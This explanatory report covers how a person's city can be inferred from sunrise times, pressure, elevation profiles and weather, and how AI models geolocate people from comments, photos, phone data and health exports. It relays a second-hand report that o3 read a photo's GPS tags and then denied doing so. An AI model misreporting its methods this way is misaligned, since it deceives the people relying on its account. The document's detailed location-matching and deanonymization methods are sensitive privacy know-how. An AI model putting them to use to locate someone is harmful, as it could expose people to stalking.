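Suppose a tag on a bird records sunrise at 02:36 UTC and sunset at 18:45 UTC on 21 June. Solar noon is at about 10:40, 80 minutes earlier than at Greenwich, which gives a longitude of 20° east. The day lasts 16 hours 9 minutes, which gives a latitude of 50° north, so the bird is near Kraków.

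At midsummer, the day is 78 minutes longer at 50° north than at 40°, so an error of one minute in the measured day length shifts the estimated latitude by about 14 km. Five days from an equinox, the difference is about six minutes, and the same error shifts the latitude by nearly 200 km. At the equinox, the day is equally long everywhere. Szarmach, Beam and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected migration patterns in a high-latitude breeding songbird*, therefore discarded light-based positions from the three weeks on either side of each equinox.

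*Combined Spatio-Temporal Impacts of Climate and Longline Fisheries*, a study that tracked seabirds (Cory's shearwaters) with leg-mounted light sensors, gives an accuracy of about 186 km, plus or minus 114 km. Later comparisons with GPS positions found larger average errors of about 300 to 400 km. A light sensor on a person would probably be less accurate, because people live under electric light and carry phones in their pockets.

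Sunrise and sunset times calculated by software are much more revealing. Weather apps display them, and a smart lamp that switches on at sunset may log the time. If both times are in Universal Time and rounded to the minute, the rounding causes an error of at most about 14 km in each direction for a midsummer day at 40° to 50° north. If the times are local, the length of the day still gives the latitude, but each possible time zone gives a different longitude.

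### Altitude and weather

An altitude reading narrows the list of cities most when it is unusual. The 2,250 metres in the invented fitness table left only a few large cities, but a reading of ten metres would fit many ports. Cities also cover a range of heights, such as 370 to 457 metres in Geneva, according to Fanourakis. A reading of 400 metres therefore fits Geneva and every other city whose range includes that height.

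An attacker can work out a phone's altitude from its pressure sensor only with a weather report from nearby. But over several days, the changes in pressure become a signal of location, because air pressure rises and falls differently in different regions. Walls barely affect air pressure, so a phone on a bedside table records the same changes as one outdoors. The table below uses invented numbers to show the change in pressure, in hectopascals (hPa), from each midnight to the next.

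| | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone | +4 | −9 | +2 | +6 |
| Geneva | +4 | −8 | +3 | +6 |
| Lyon | +5 | −8 | +2 | +5 |
| Hamburg | −6 | +3 | +7 | −2 |

The squared differences between the phone's pressure changes and each city's add up to 2 for Geneva, 3 for Lyon and 333 for Hamburg. The comparison uses only changes, so the phone's altitude doesn't matter. It rules out Hamburg but can't separate Geneva from Lyon, which are close enough to share most of their weather. The absolute pressure can then separate them, because Geneva is roughly 200 metres higher, which lowers its pressure by about 23 hPa.

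Biologists track birds with tags that record air pressure, using a method described by Nussbaumer, Gravey and colleagues (2023) in *Global positioning with animal‐borne pressure sensors*. *Multi-sensor geolocators unveil global and local movements in an Alpine-breeding long-distance migrant* applied the method using a global archive of hourly weather that divides the map into squares about 27 km wide. Software scores each square by how well its pressure history matches the tag's, and by whether the tag's pressure level fits an altitude that exists there.

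Szarmach and colleagues put tags that measured light and pressure on 30 warblers in Anchorage, Alaska, and recaptured six a year later. All six had wintered in the southeastern United States. The pressure readings gave more precise routes and dates than the light readings alone.

The method should in principle work on people, though these studies tested it only on birds. Going up ten floors lowers the pressure by about 3.5 hPa, as much as a change in the weather can, so an attacker would have to separate the two effects, for example by using only night-time readings. The weather must also change enough, because in steady weather pressure changes by less than 0.04 hPa per hour, according to Fanourakis, and many places would then look alike.

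An attacker could compare outdoor temperatures with weather archives in the same way. A sensor on the wrist or in a pocket mostly measures body heat or a heated room, but some fitness apps attach a weather service's temperature to each workout, which is a much cleaner signal. If one city in ten matched the recorded temperature on any given day, three independent days would narrow 1,000 cities to about one. In practice an attacker would need more days, because warm spells last and neighbouring cities share them.

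### Elevation profiles with the map hidden

Runners and cyclists often share an elevation profile, a graph of altitude along a route, while hiding the map. For *Understanding the Potential Risks of Sharing Elevation Information on Fitness Applications* (2020), Meteriz, Yıldıran and colleagues surveyed 60 people who used fitness apps outdoors. Of these, 25 thought hiding the map and sharing only statistics was enough to protect their privacy, and another 18 thought it might be.

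The researchers then tested whether software could work out the location from the elevation profile. They repeated the tests with more methods in a 2024 follow-up, *Learning Location From Shared Elevation Profiles in Fitness Apps* (Meteriz-Yildiran, Yildiran and colleagues). Both papers consider three attackers, who differ in what they know beforehand.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker wants to know | Test data | Best accuracy, 2020 | Best accuracy, 2024 |
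| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The target's past workouts | Which of the target's usual regions | 736 workouts by one athlete in four regions | 95.8% | 99.8% |
| The target's city | Which district | Routes in six areas with two to six districts each | 68–87%, depending on the area | 78–99.5%, depending on the area |
| Profiles from a list of cities | Which city | 6,920 routes in ten US places | 93.9% | 95.4% |

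The 2020 paper's summary gives a single range for all three attackers, 59.59% to 95.83%. The top figure is for the attacker who already has the target's workout history. About 35% of the target's routes overlapped, so the software may often have recognised a familiar route. The four-region test also used only 18 workouts from each region.

The software processed the profiles in two ways. One replaced each altitude with a short code and counted how often each sequence of up to eight codes occurred, as if the profile were text. The other drew each profile as a line graph coloured by altitude and used image recognition. Both kept the actual altitudes, so the software could learn that a route at 1,800 metres was probably in Colorado Springs and one at two metres might be in Miami. In 2024, the best method for identifying the city used the altitudes directly. Meteriz-Yildiran and colleagues attribute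 its success to the cities' different elevation ranges.

#### How often the software named the right city

The ten-city data were very uneven. Tampa supplied only 83 of the 6,920 routes, while New York supplied 2,437, so software that always answered "New York" would have been right 35% of the time. Meteriz and colleagues avoided this problem in their text-based tests by sampling 82 routes from each city.

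The 93.9% is still misleading. The same row of results gives a recall of 70.2%, which is the average share of each city's routes that the software assigned to the right city. When all cities supply equally many routes, recall and ordinary accuracy must be the same. The likely explanation is that the accuracy figure counts ten yes-or-no decisions per route, such as "Miami or not?" and "Tampa or not?". A wrong answer then gets only two decisions wrong, one for the city it names and one for the true city:

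reported accuracy = 1 − 2 × (1 − share of routes placed correctly) ÷ number of cities

With ten cities and 70.2% of routes placed correctly, the formula gives 94.0%. It also matches the figures for three, five, seven and eight cities to within half a percentage point. It explains why the reported accuracy rises from 80% with three cities to 94% with ten, although a longer list should make the task harder. Random guessing among ten cities scores 82% by this measure.

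So the software probably named the right city for about 70% of routes, seven times as often as guessing would. If the 2024 paper calculated its 95.4% the same way, that figure corresponds to about 77%. But the 2024 results seem to mix two scales, because with ten cities the yes-or-no scale can't go below 80%, and some of the neural networks scored about 12%. This makes the paper's comparison between methods unreliable.

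The same correction lowers the district attack's results more. In one 2020 test on New York's boroughs, split into six areas, the reported accuracy was 72.8%, but the recall was 18.1%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Districts of one city are probably harder to tell apart because their altitudes are similar.

#### Altitudes from a map and a list of ten

Meteriz and colleagues took the altitudes for the city and district tests from Google Maps instead of from devices, so the training and test data came from the same source and had none of a watch's measurement errors. They kept the altitudes to three decimal places, far more precision than a watch can provide. Results with real recordings could be noticeably worse.

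The tests in both papers were also closed-set, meaning that every route came from one of the ten places and the software had to choose one of them. It would therefore have given a run in Lyon an American label.

By Bayes' rule, a profile that gives the true city a 70% probability among ten equally likely cities would give it only about 2% among 1,000. Cities at unusual altitudes would remain much easier to identify, and coastal cities would be harder.

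The attack also needs the altitude at many points along the route. A total such as "120 metres climbed" doesn't include the starting altitude. The 2024 paper excludes everyday activity, partly because watches record it mainly as totals.

### Language, apps and step counts

Language and units usually point to a country. A file in Fahrenheit and miles probably comes from the United States, while miles with Celsius suggest Britain. Language can occasionally suggest a city, as Icelandic does, because about two-thirds of Icelanders live in or around Reykjavik. But people keep their language when they move, so a phone set to Polish may well be in Chicago.

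The apps on a phone may also suggest a country. Sekara, Alessandretti and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage*, studied a year of app use by 3.5 million people in 33 countries. They measured how many people a few apps single out, but didn't test whether apps reveal the country. In samples of 20,000 people from each country, five randomly chosen apps singled out 66.5% of Americans and 41.2% of Finns. A person singled out this way would therefore be only about 1.6 times as likely to be American as Finnish, given equal numbers of each.

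The apps' names should be far more informative. Knowing the four least popular apps a person used was enough to single out 91.2% of people in the whole dataset, compared with 21.8% for four random apps. Rare apps probably include many local ones, such as those of a regional bank or a city's bus company. A single bus app could reveal the city to anyone who recognised it, although some people keep such apps after a holiday.

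Daily step counts are much weaker evidence, even for telling countries apart. Suppose people average 7,000 steps a day in one country and 3,500 in another, with a standard deviation in both of 3,055, the figure Althoff and colleagues measured in the United States. If the two countries were equally likely, the best guess from a person's average would be right about 72% of the time. Most pairs of countries differ far less, and an attacker would have to choose among many countries.

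### Signals by precision

The table lists the signals roughly from most to least precise. Its last column applies to a file like the watch user's, which contains only daily summaries.

| Signal | Approximate precision | Reference data needed | Still present in daily summaries? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet address, fixed line | Typically 3–16 km | Address database | No, but online services see it |
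| Calculated sunrise and sunset | About 15 km, far from the equinoxes | Astronomical formulas | Yes, if the file lists them; longitude also needs the time zone |
| Air pressure over several days | Squares of about 27 km, tested on birds | Global weather archive | Rarely |
| Outdoor temperature over several days | Probably a region | Weather archive | Sometimes, with workouts |
| Internet address, mobile | Typically 180–210 km | Address database | No, but online services see it |
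| Measured daylight | About 190–400 km, tested on birds | Astronomical formulas | No |
| Elevation profile | One of ten US places, right about 70% of the time | Labelled profiles from each city | No, only total climb |
| Altitude | All cities at a similar height | List of city altitudes | Only if the file gives heights above sea level |
| Time zone and clock changes | A country or a band of longitudes | Time-zone rules | Yes, if the file gives the zone, Universal Time or both sleep times and durations |
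| Language and units | A country or a group of countries | General knowledge | Often |
| Names of apps | Probably a country, or a city for local apps | Where each app is popular | No |
| Daily steps | Almost none | Average steps in each place | Yes |

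## What can AI models infer about location from text, photos and phone records?

An attacker needs a weather archive to locate someone from air pressure readings, and a set of labelled routes to locate someone from an elevation profile. Text and photos need less preparation, because a general-purpose AI model has already learned from its training data which plants, road signs and turns of phrase are typical of which places. Anyone can upload a comment or a holiday photo and ask where it comes from.

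### Comments on a forum

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including location, income and sex. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, got 85.5% of the attributes right with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. For location alone, its first guess was right 86.2% of the time, and it had to name the place itself rather than choose from a list.

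In one comment, which the researchers wrote to resemble the real ones, the commenter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a hook turn, a right turn made from the left-hand lane. GPT-4 answered Melbourne, where drivers make these turns at some intersections.

The 86.2% covers only users whose location the researchers had inferred from their comments and were at least quite certain of. After reading all 520 profiles, the researchers had such a label for 232 users. GPT-4 matched it for 200 of them, or 38% of all 520. The users came from forums the researchers had chosen because people reveal personal details there. The labels are inferences, not confirmed addresses, so if a clue misled both the researchers and the model, the model's answer would count as correct.

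After the researchers ran the comments through commercial software that masks places, organisations, events and dates, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time. Masking lowered accuracy most when a writer had stated an attribute outright. Across all attributes, accuracy on the easiest labels fell from 85% to 44%.

A chatbot could also steer a conversation towards such clues. In a simulation, the researchers secretly instructed one copy of GPT-4 to find out where its conversation partner lived. Another copy played a user who was told to keep this private. The first copy got the location right in 60.3% of 224 conversations. Real people might be more or less careful than a simulated user.

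People are poor at noticing these clues. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short synthetic texts and asked which attributes a model could infer from each. The participants did only slightly better than chance. When they knew the attribute and tried to rewrite the text to hide it, they succeeded 28% of the time.

### From a pseudonym to a name

Comments with no clues about location can still lead to a city if they reveal who wrote them. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested such identification on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each user. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the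 others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues didn't score locations, but a LinkedIn profile usually lists an employer and often a city. Their 67% success rate is probably too high for people who are trying to stay anonymous, since everyone in the test had published their real name on the forum. They expect the share of wrong names to change less for such people than the share of right ones, because an agent that abstains when the evidence is weak should also abstain on harder profiles.

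They also tested the agent on people who had reason to expect anonymity. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify the 33 who had discussed their past research. It named nine correctly and two wrongly, as far as the researchers could tell by checking each match by hand.

To test larger crowds, the researchers replaced the agent with a fixed series of steps and reversed the task. They started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News:

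- A model turns each user's posts into a short profile.
- Software converts every profile into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar profiles get similar numbers. It then picks the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
- A cheap model chooses the likeliest of the 100, or none.
- A stronger model checks the chosen pair and gives a confidence score.

An attacker can then keep only the most confident matches. At a cut-off where 99% of the matches were right, this method found 45.1% of the accounts. The embeddings alone found 4.4%, and an older method that compared fixed attributes such as cities, schools and programming languages found 0.1%.

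The success rate fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. At a looser cut-off, where 90% of matches were correct, the method found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Extending this trend to 100 million candidates gives about 27%, but that pool is more than 1,000 times the size of the largest one tested.

The amount of text matters more. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' film comments into two sets and tried to match users across the sets using only their opinions about films. At the 90% cut-off, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

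### The photo craze of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models that could crop and enlarge parts of a picture while working on an answer. Mireshghallah and Li describe how people began uploading photos of dimly lit bars and random street corners to ChatGPT, which often named the right place within minutes. OpenAI cited uses such as emergency response and said it had trained the models to refuse requests for private information, according to PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025).

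The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes one attempt in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*. He gave o3 a photo of a house, a bit of road and some hills, taken outside a bar in El Granada, California. The model worked for almost seven minutes and cropped the photo about 25 times. It based its answer on a Californian-style number plate, poppies, an olive tree, pastel cottages and the shape of the hills. Its first guess was Cambria, about 200 miles away. Its second guess, the coast from Half Moon Bay to El Granada, was right.

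Willison later discovered that o3 had access to his approximate location, which it gave as Half Moon Bay, so its second guess may have come partly from his account rather than the photo. He had already switched off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations because the model used it. Google's Gemini app explicitly cited his current location in its answer. He then tried o3 on photos from rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires, thousands of miles from his home, and found the answers convincing.

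Photo files can also contain EXIF tags, hidden data that a camera stores with the picture, often including GPS coordinates. Willison relays a Hacker News user's report that o3 read these tags with a short program and then denied it, although the step was visible in its reasoning. This is a single second-hand report, but it shows why a tester should remove the tags, for example by using a screenshot of the photo, rather than rely on the model's account of how it found the place.

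The tags can also be false, and o3 didn't always rely on them. *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) describes a test by Sam Patterson, a highly ranked player of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where a street scene is. Patterson put false coordinates near Bangkok in a photo and reminded o3 to read them, but the model rejected them because they didn't fit the scene. o3 guessed closer than Patterson in only two of five rounds, but by enough to win narrowly on points.

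### 500 photos from California

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond such anecdotes with a controlled test called DoxBench. The researchers took 500 photos with iPhones in six parts of California, including selfies, homes and scenes reflected in car bodies or glass. They asked 13 models for an address and compared the answers with the true coordinates. They also gave the task to 268 people recruited online, who could search the web but had little experience guessing locations. The table shows some results for a single guess per photo.

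| Guesser | Photos answered | Median error | Mean error | Within 564 m, of all photos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 99% | 37 km | 140 km | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 11 km | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 15 km | 20% |
| o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 14 km | 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 31 km | 167 km | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24% | 30 km | 145 km | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 2.0 km | 6% |

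The 564-metre threshold comes from California's privacy law, which treats any location within 1,850 feet as "precise". The three strongest models came within that distance two to three times as often as people did.

The errors cover only the photos that each guesser answered, so GPT-4o looks like the best model even though it answered just 13% of the photos. It sometimes left photos unanswered that it was able to locate. When the researchers told it to list the visual clues before answering, it answered 74% of the photos it had previously left unanswered, with a median error of 15.5 km.

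To compare guessers that answer different numbers of photos, Luo and colleagues count bits:

bits = H + a × log₂(A ÷ (π × median error × mean error))

Here a is the share of photos answered, and A is the Earth's land area, 148 million square kilometres. The fraction is how many times smaller the search area becomes after an answer. H, which is at most one bit, is credit for whatever the guesser's decision to answer or not might reveal. GPT-5 scores 16.3 bits and the people 13.1. The published scores are 100 times larger. The measure assumes that a photo is equally likely to come from anywhere on land, so some of these bits come only from ruling out deserts and ice sheets, where few people take selfies.

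DoxBench was also easier than a worldwide test. The photographers deliberately included features such as house numbers and number plates, and all the photos came from six areas of California, so anyone who recognised the state and named one of its big cities would often be fairly close. Photos of homes were harder to locate than photos of people in public places. When the scene appeared only as a reflection, the models got within 564 metres about 3.5% of the time.

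A smaller test suggests the results aren't specific to California. On 50 Street View images from several US states, o3 had a median error of 6.4 km without web search and 1.1 km with it. It came within 564 metres on 17 of the images with search and on eight without.

### Ordinary photos from around the world

Shi, Xiao and colleagues report the most recent accuracy figures in *Not Where You Think* (October 2026). They collected 525 outdoor photos from six world regions and removed famous landmarks, visible metadata and anything else that directly gave away the location. In their method, a model first lists the clues in a photo without guessing the location, then narrows it from country to state, city, neighbourhood and street, searching the web at each stage. The table gives the share of photos for which the guess fell within each distance.

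| Distance from the true place | GPT-5-mini, plain question | GPT-5-mini, plain question with web search | GPT-5-mini, full method | Gemini-3-Flash, full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 km | 8% | 11% | 17% | 26% |
| 25 km (a city) | 39% | 38% | 48% | 58% |
| 200 km | 54% | 54% | 67% | 79% |
| 2,500 km | 86% | 83% | 87% | 95% |

Given one photo, a model can identify roughly the right city, from anywhere in the world, more than half the time. Gemini-3-Flash cost about 17 cents per photo. Both models are small, inexpensive versions, so the strongest current models would probably do better.

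The models' errors can be very large. Gemini-3-Flash had a median error of 9 km, but its mean error was 521 km because it placed a few photos on the wrong continent. An attacker with a single photo can't easily tell whether the model's guess is close or far off.

One possible weakness of the test is that 479 of its 525 photos came from existing research collections, including 97 from DoxBench, so some may have been in the models' training data, along with their locations. The other 46 were new photos by the research team.

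*AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) tested how well models could locate South Korean street scenes, either alone or with a caption like those people write on social media. Captions that contained clues to the location raised accuracy substantially, and having a caption affected the result more than the model's size or design did.

### Contacts, calendars and photos on a phone

A phone holds many such clues at once. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app called PRIVA-SEE to find out what an advertising company could learn from these clues. The 465 American participants gave the app access to their contacts, calendar, photos and current GPS position, and on iPhones, their reminders as well. Two freely available Llama models then made five inferences about each participant, who rated their accuracy.

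| Participants' rating | Share of inferences |
| --- | --- |
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

Location accounted for 24.7% of the inferences, more than any other subject. But many of these may not have required much inference, because the software had converted the GPS position into a street address before the model saw it. The models cited location data in 36.3% of their explanations, more often than any other source.

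Even with GPS, the models had to guess what the position meant. Some participants said they were at a doctor's office, not at home as the model had assumed. Such errors made up 3.4% of the inaccuracies. A third of all inaccuracies were wrong guesses about income, which the models inferred from the wealth of a person's neighbourhood or from other hints.

The contact list is a better example of inferring a place from data that aren't meant to record one. For each contact, the models received only the name, the organisation and the telephone area code. An American area code shows the region where a number was issued. People often keep their number when they move, so a single code is weak evidence of where someone lives, but the codes from a whole contact list are much stronger evidence.

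Suppose 45 of a man's 100 contacts have Portland area codes, 30 have Boston codes and the rest are scattered. He has probably lived in both cities, but the codes don't show which came first. A contact named after a Portland dental practice, or a calendar entry for next week at a Portland school, would suggest he lives there now. Some organisation names in the study included the name of a city, such as the local branch of a national charity.

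Participants rated 62.3% of inferences as accurate when the model's explanation mentioned area codes, the highest share for any kind of evidence. The figure was 59.3% for calendar entries and reminders, 53.9% for contacts and 52.9% for screenshots. These figures cover every kind of inference, including guesses about family or religion, so 62.3% isn't the rate at which area codes revealed someone's city. The explanations also may not show what the model relied on. Measuring what contacts alone reveal about place would require running the app without GPS, but every participant had to share their position.

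The ratings are generous in one way, since vague statements are easy to get right. One inference described the person as a homeowner with a moderate to high income in a suburban area, which fits millions of Americans. Others were very specific, and 1.9% contained an exact address. Radway and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, because a large company would have more data, more computing power and better models.

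### Why the model can supply the reference data

The clues in these tests are useful because they vary strongly from place to place and people have written about them so often that a model has learned where they occur.

Suppose 1% of the people in a forum about commuting live in Melbourne, and that they are 500 times as likely as everyone else to mention a hook turn. By Bayes' rule, one such comment raises the probability that its author lives in Melbourne from 1% to about 83%. The 500-to-1 ratio equals about 9 bits of evidence. In the earlier example of a New Yorker's average daily steps, the ratio was only 1.11, or about 0.15 bits.

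Several weaker clues can also reveal a location when combined. In one photo from the test by Shi and colleagues, the model read the signs of a cosmetics shop, a jeweller and a bowling restaurant. All three are chains with branches in many cities, but the model identified a shopping district in Austin, Texas, that has all three, and gave the district's coordinates.

Staab and colleagues' results suggest that much of this knowledge is already in the model. They graded each label by how hard it would be for a person to infer. One grade was for labels that usually required a web search but little reasoning, for example looking up the name of a local drink. GPT-4 had no web access, yet it got 84% of these right, compared with 78% of the labels that needed more reasoning but no search. More than half of the labels that needed a search were locations.

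Web search adds detail that a model hasn't memorised. In the worldwide photo test, adding search to a plain question raised GPT-5-mini's share of guesses within 1 km from 8% to 11%, but did not raise its share within 25 km. Search apparently didn't help the model recognise the right city, while finding the right street depended more on checking a particular shop or junction.

Different clues also locate a photo at different scales. Among the photos Gemini-3-Flash placed to within 1 km, 69% contained a useful sign, and 66% contained small street fixtures that helped. For photos it placed only to within 200 km, it relied mostly on landscape type, plants and climate. Luo and colleagues saw the same difference when they covered a steel cross in a photo of a church in Suzhou, China. The model o3 named the church when the cross was visible, and could still name the city from the water and the skyline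 when it was covered.

Models learn about places from their training data, so their accuracy should depend on how much people have published about a place. Wang, Shao and Kim found that the models' guesses in South Korea leaned towards the main cities. The same lean can arise because more photos come from big cities, which makes a big city the likelier guess. With either explanation, someone in a small town may be harder to locate than the averages suggest.

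## Can a model name a user's city from health and motion data?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this. Research on AI models and wearable data covers other skills, such as adding up a week's steps or recognising that someone is cooking. The best available answer is therefore a prediction based on which data assistants receive, how well models work with such data, and how much the data vary from city to city.

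### Which data assistants receive

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Four days later, Anthropic announced that Claude could read Apple Health and Health Connect, which collect readings from watches and fitness apps on iPhones and Android phones respectively, according to the5krunner's *OpenAI and Anthropic Just Got Fitness Data Access* (2026). Both companies offer these features only in the United States. Claude users need a paid plan, while OpenAI opened its feature to free accounts in July, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

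Anthropic's *Use Claude with iOS apps* lists the Apple Health data that Claude can read with permission. The list covers steps, distance, flights climbed, sleep, heart rate, body measurements and nutrition, along with the type, duration, distance, heart rate and calories of workouts. It doesn't include workout routes, altitude, time zone or outdoor temperature, and Claude needs a separate permission to read the phone's location.

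the5krunner reports that the connections also include GPS routes, but Anthropic's list doesn't support this for Claude. Apple Health can share routes, since Google includes them, with maps, among the data its own health app receives from Apple Health. Anthropic could therefore ask for them later.

OpenAI doesn't publish a comparable list. Users choose which categories to share, and what ChatGPT receives depends on the app that recorded the data, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. An outsider can't tell from this whether ChatGPT receives routes. Health Connect's data types include elevation gained and floors climbed, according to Google's *Learn about Health Connect*, but neither gives a height above sea level.

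A model connected to a fitness app may not need to infer the user's city. Strava, an app for runners and cyclists, launched a connection to Claude that can access GPS data, according to T3's *Strava gives Claude access to your entire training history*. Strava also shares workout routes with Meta's assistant, according to Meta's *How to connect and use fitness apps with AI glasses*.

People can also export their whole Apple Health record and upload the file. The export includes times with their offset from Universal Time, and outdoor workouts often come with a temperature and a GPS route. The watch user may therefore reveal much more by uploading a file than by using Claude's built-in connection.

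Health data can also appear alongside more obvious clues. ChatGPT can now use connected data in any conversation, and it can connect to patient records from American hospital systems. The name of a local hospital would reveal a patient's city even without step counts.

In July, OpenAI said it wouldn't train its models on conversations that use connected health data, whatever the user's settings. Its *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November 2026, now allows it to use those conversations to improve its models, depending on the user's settings, but still rules out training on the synced data themselves.

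### How well models work with sensor data

Early results were poor. In May 2024, researchers gave GPT-4 a day of motion, door and temperature readings from a flat and asked what the resident had been doing. The model was right for about 14 of the 24 hours. It reported lunch and dinner at times when the kitchen sensors had recorded nothing, and it missed the hours when the resident was out. GPT-4o did worse when the researchers repeated the test that November.

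The researchers then told both models to continue without any data, and both still produced a believable daily routine. A model asked for a city could also name a plausible one without basing it on the file.

Newer models write programs to analyse the data, which helps with some tasks much more than others. In *HEARTS*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models this way on 110 health-signal tasks, scored from 0 to 1. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.94 on calculating statistics but only 0.57 on inferring something about a person, such as whether they had Parkinson's disease. A naive baseline scored 0.45 on the inference tasks, and published specialised software scored 0.86 on a subset of them.

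Models from late 2026 reliably answer simple questions about wearable data. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) simulated 45 days of data for each of ten people and added common flaws, such as missing days or a phone and a watch both counting the same steps. It then asked nine models 100 questions about the data.

| Model | Correct with all the data in the prompt | Correct with tools for fetching data |
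| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 96% | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 82% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 44% |

Gemini scored only 82% mainly because 18 of its runs hit the output limit before giving an answer. On a harder public question set about wearable data, GPT-6.2 Astra got 65% right and Claude Fable 5.2 got 67%, again with all the data in the prompt.

Neither study tested the newest models with code execution, which an attacker would probably use. Code may also matter more than the choice of model. In *SensingAgents* (2026), separate tools processed the raw motion signals, and a language model inferred the activity from short summaries. Accuracy ranged from 73% to 80% across five models.

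These results suggest that a model would be better at inferring someone's city from a list of temperatures than from their walking habits. Comparing temperatures with weather records is a calculation, which models that run code do well, while inferring a city from walking habits would resemble the tasks on which models do badly.

Models' answers can also be inconsistent. In early 2026, a Washington Post columnist gave ChatGPT a decade of Apple Watch data and repeatedly asked it to grade his heart health. ChatGPT's grades ranged from F to B and Claude's from C to B−, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, which doesn't specify the model versions. OpenAI told him it couldn't reproduce the swings. Guesses at a city could vary just as much, so a tester should ask more than once.

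### Two users in Atlanta

Whether a model can name a user's city depends heavily on which data the file contains, as the following calculation shows. Suppose an assistant has a million users spread over 1,000 cities, and 2,000 of them, or 0.2%, live in Atlanta. Two of those 2,000 upload three months of data. The shares below are invented for illustration.

User A's file contains daily steps, distance and sleep times in local time, which is close to what Anthropic's list allows. Suppose 1% of users in Atlanta have averages like A's, compared with 0.6% of users elsewhere. That gives 20 matching users in Atlanta and 5,988 in other cities, so the probability that A lives in Atlanta rises from 0.2% to 0.33%.

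This is probably generous to the attacker, because it makes A's averages 1.67 times as likely in Atlanta as elsewhere, while the earlier comparison of step counts in New York and less walkable cities gave a ratio of only 1.11. Even if A's exact sequence of daily steps is unique in the world, its rarity cancels out of the calculation. A careful model would still name the largest city on the list, or say that it can't tell.

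User B's file also includes the phone's time zone, the altitude of the bedroom and the outdoor temperature during each workout. The table shows how many users remain as the attacker uses each one.

| Data used so far | Users in Atlanta | Users in other cities on US Eastern Time | Users elsewhere | Probability of Atlanta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,000 | 118,000 | 880,000 | 0.2% |
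| Time zone | 2,000 | 118,000 | 0 | 1.7% |
| Altitude of 290–320 m | 800 | 4,720 | 0 | 14% |
| Temperatures that match Atlanta's weather | 400 | 47 | 0 | 89% |

The altitude row assumes that 40% of Atlanta's users and 4% of other users on Eastern Time sleep at that height. Many big cities in this time zone are near sea level, but Akron, Ohio, is about as high as Atlanta. Weather can distinguish the two because Akron is much colder in winter.

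The last row assumes that the temperatures match Atlanta's records for half of the users who live there, allowing for errors, and for 1% of the others. Many of the remaining 47 people would probably live nearby, in places such as Greenville, South Carolina, which has a similar altitude and weather. A wrong guess could still be only a few hours' drive from the user's actual city.

B's file provides about 8.8 of the 9 bits needed to identify Atlanta, and A's provides about 0.7. Adding A's steps and sleep to B's other data would raise the 89% only to about 93%.

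The result for B depends heavily on the assumptions. If the temperatures matched for 10% of users in the other cities instead of 1%, the probability would be 46%. It would also be lower for someone in Boston, because a low altitude rules out few cities on the east coast. If 50% of Boston's users and 40% of the others slept at the recorded height, and everything else stayed the same, the probability of Boston would be about 51%.

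Claude's Apple Health connection works only in the United States, so using it also reveals the user's country. If a quarter of the million users were American, knowing this would raise the probability of Atlanta from 0.2% to 0.8%, a larger increase than all of A's health data produced. Adding A's data would bring it to 1.3%.

### What weather archives and elevation maps add

B's 89% depends on the model being able to look up detailed reference data. A model working from memory may know that Atlanta is roughly 300 metres above sea level, but not how its residents' homes are spread over different heights, so it would have to accept a wide range of altitudes. If that range covered 95% of Atlanta's users and 25% of the others on Eastern Time, the probability of Atlanta after the altitude step would be 6%, compared with 14% using an elevation map and figures for where people live.

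A model may also have learned that Atlanta has mild winters, but it is unlikely to have learned the temperature there at 7:00 on a particular Tuesday. If its general knowledge of climates matched 80% of the remaining Atlanta users and 20% of the others, the probability that a user lives in Atlanta would reach about 20%, compared with 89% using both sources.

With a weather archive, a short program could compare the workout temperatures with each city's records, adding up squared differences as in the air pressure example. Comparing 30 workouts with 1,000 cities would involve 30,000 temperatures, which a computer could process in seconds once it had the data. The program checks every city in the same way, so it doesn't need a likely answer such as Atlanta to start from. The workout temperatures must be outdoor temperatures, such as those from a weather service, not wrist sensor readings.

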